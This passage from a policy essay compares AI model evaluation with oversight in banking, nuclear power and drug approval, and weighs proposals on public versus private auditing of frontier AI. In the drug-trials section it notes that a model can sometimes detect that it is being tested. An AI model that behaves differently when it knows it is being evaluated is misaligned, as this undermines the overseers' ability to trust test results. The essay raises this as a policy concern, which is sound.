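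Different banks' models gave very different answers for similar assets. In 2017 the committee agreed on a floor, which requires a bank using its own models to count at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets that a standard method would give. If the standard method gives $100 billion, the bank must count at least $72.5 billion, even if its own models give $50 billion. The banks kept their models, but the regulators limited how much a bank could gain from a low estimate of its risk.

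Something similar might suit AI. A developer's own tests could justify somewhat lighter safeguards than a public test would require, but only down to a floor. Setting that floor would take a standard method that works on every company, even a crude one, and nobody has one for dangerous capabilities. Banks can also compare their models' predictions with actual loan losses every year, but there is no equivalent record for bioweapons or loss of control.

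### Resident inspectors and bank supervisors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors in their own offices at power plants. The largest American banks get similarly close supervision, with less emphasis on being on site. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, according to the essay on continuous supervision. The banks send these teams daily, weekly and monthly figures, and supervisors can question staff and attend internal meetings. The companies still run the plants and banks, manage the risks and keep the records, but the state has the right to inspect whatever it chooses and to impose penalties.

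The essay counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier. Giving each company a team as large as those the Federal Reserve uses would take 45 to 120 people in total. That is more than the American testing centre can afford, but a small number by the standards of bank supervision. The regulated companies could pay for these teams through fees, as is common in finance.

This resembles the embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised, but AI evaluators have much less power. They can look, warn and publish, but nobody outside the company can stop anything, a complaint that Rosenbacke and colleagues make about most laboratories. A bank that annoys its supervisors can expect a deeper investigation, whereas an AI company can choose different evaluators.

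Dedicated supervision also has a drawback. Supervisors who spend years with one company may come to see things its way or hope for a better-paid job there, and they could use their wide discretion to go easy on it. According to the essay, this is the one problem that close supervision makes worse. The essay also concedes that AI has no agreed measures of risk like those in banking and nuclear engineering, such as the expected frequency of damage to a reactor core, but argues that this strengthens the case for flexible supervisors over fixed rules. That seems right, but without an agreed measure, a supervisor also has less to point to when the company disagrees.

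Supervision can also miss trouble in smaller firms. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) begins with the spring 2023 closures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, three of the four largest bank failures in US history by nominal assets. None was among the eight giant banks that are supervised most intensively, so the failures provide little evidence about how well that model works. They do show the risk of reserving the most intensive supervision for the biggest companies. In AI, a list of the companies that need it could be out of date within about a year, as smaller developers learn to reproduce what only the leaders could do before.

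### Drug trials

Drug companies design, pay for and run the trials of their own products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the rules for evidence, sees the plan before a company tests a new drug on people, examines the results and decides whether the company may sell it. Approval before sale became mandatory after a 1937 medicine killed more than 100 people, and the thalidomide tragedy of 1957 to 1961 led to stricter requirements for proof that drugs work, as Brundage and colleagues recount. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that fund many of the FDA's reviewers.

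The FDA leaves trials to the companies but can keep a drug off the market, whereas AISI runs its own tests but can't block a release. Few people would call the FDA powerless, even though it depends on industry for almost all its evidence. A company that withholds data or runs a poor trial mostly hurts itself, because it must show that its drug is safe and effective. The fees that companies pay the FDA also threaten its independence less than a developer's payment threatens an evaluator's, since a drug company can't choose a different regulator. The fees do give the industry some influence, because the fee agreements set targets for how fast the agency must work.

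A government that copied the FDA by letting AI developers run all their own tests would lack a comparably trusted method for judging the results. The FDA can ask for a randomised comparison with a placebo, a method that statisticians have refined for decades. Drug trials often take years, a delay that no AI company would accept before a launch. Unlike a drug, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. A drug's chemical make-up also stays the same after approval, while a developer can change a model within weeks.

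The state still depended on companies for evidence in all four of these industries, but it gained the power to set the rules, inspect the records and penalise or refuse. This supports the optimists' view that a government can escape dependence on a company's goodwill, but also the pessimists' view that much of the knowledge stays where people build the product. The changes were more abrupt than either group tends to picture. Drug regulators gained powers after people died, and aviation regulators let their control weaken until more people died. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms of control and drew a more hopeful lesson, that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest.

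### Who should do which tests

Stein and colleagues turn their nine cases into a rule for dividing the work between public and private bodies. They split an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and they ask the same questions about each part:

1. How critical is the work? It is critical if the possible harm to outsiders is great, the risks are poorly understood, checking the company's claims is expensive, or the information is sensitive. Critical work should go to a public body or to someone it appoints.
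2. If the work is less critical, who can do it efficiently? This depends on who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them cheaply, and on how many audits there are.
3. Which kind of auditor fits the answers?

Under this rule, a government body would test whether a model with its safeguards removed could help make a biological weapon, because the information is sensitive and the tests need deep access. A private firm under public oversight could check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, or run an ordinary benchmark. Stein and colleagues expect all sides, including developers, to help design the methods.

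They also estimate how many people a public body would need by scaling the staff of existing regulators to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue, as the American industry had in 2024.

| Existing field | Public audit staff | Scaled to AI's 2024 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
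| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a country like the US would need hundreds of people if AI remains as risky and concentrated as it looks. This is a rough estimate because the scaled figures differ by a factor of up to 20 among the fields with the most public involvement (nuclear cybersecurity, aviation and medical devices). They also assume that the work grows with revenue, though the number of new models might matter more. Their study shows which of the nine arrangements exist under which conditions, but it doesn't measure how well any of them works. They assume that a good fit makes an arrangement effective, which the FAA's record with Boeing gives reason to doubt.

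Under the rule, as risks become better understood and tests more standard, work should move from public bodies to private auditors, and auditors should need sensitive information only when they suspect a problem. AI testing is a long way from that point, because a test is hard to turn into a standard if models solve it as quickly as they solved Zero Energy. Governments therefore have the most to do under the rule now, when they have the least experience.

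Brundage and colleagues, writing two years later, studied many of the same industries and reached a different conclusion. They want private organisations to do most of the auditing, partly because they doubt governments can keep up and partly because they don't want one institution to hold so much power over AI. Leicht, in *Send Them In*, shares the worry about power, and fears that too large a role for national security agencies would weaken democratic control. He wants the US government to strengthen outside evaluators and secure their access to the companies. Stein and colleagues would also leave many audits to private firms, but they differ from Brundage and colleagues on who should test for the worst dangers. AISI's results suggest that a government can do this testing well when it pays for it, while the American centre's loss of directors and small budget are what Brundage and colleagues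 would predict.

Private evaluation failed before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same in AI and propose a public or independent body to decide which evaluators qualify, with a separate fund to choose and pay them. There is no agreement yet on what makes an evaluator competent or a method valid, so they would introduce the requirements in stages, starting with what the body can check now, such as expertise and record-keeping.

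Kalkar and colleagues also say that the body that approves evaluators should do no evaluations itself, to avoid a conflict of interest. Stein and colleagues instead want AI institutes both to test models and to review other auditors' work. The paper on policing partly supports the separation, warning that an institution with most of the expertise may become the only one able to judge its own evaluations. But an agency that stops doing technical work may lose the ability to recognise bad work by others, which it would need to supervise evaluators. Two separate public bodies would in principle solve both problems, but they would compete for the same few specialists.

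Even a mostly private system would sometimes need the government to act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators take serious concerns to a government body if the company's board or another overseer fails to resolve them. The company would presumably dispute the finding, and officials would have to decide, perhaps within days, which side understood the model better.
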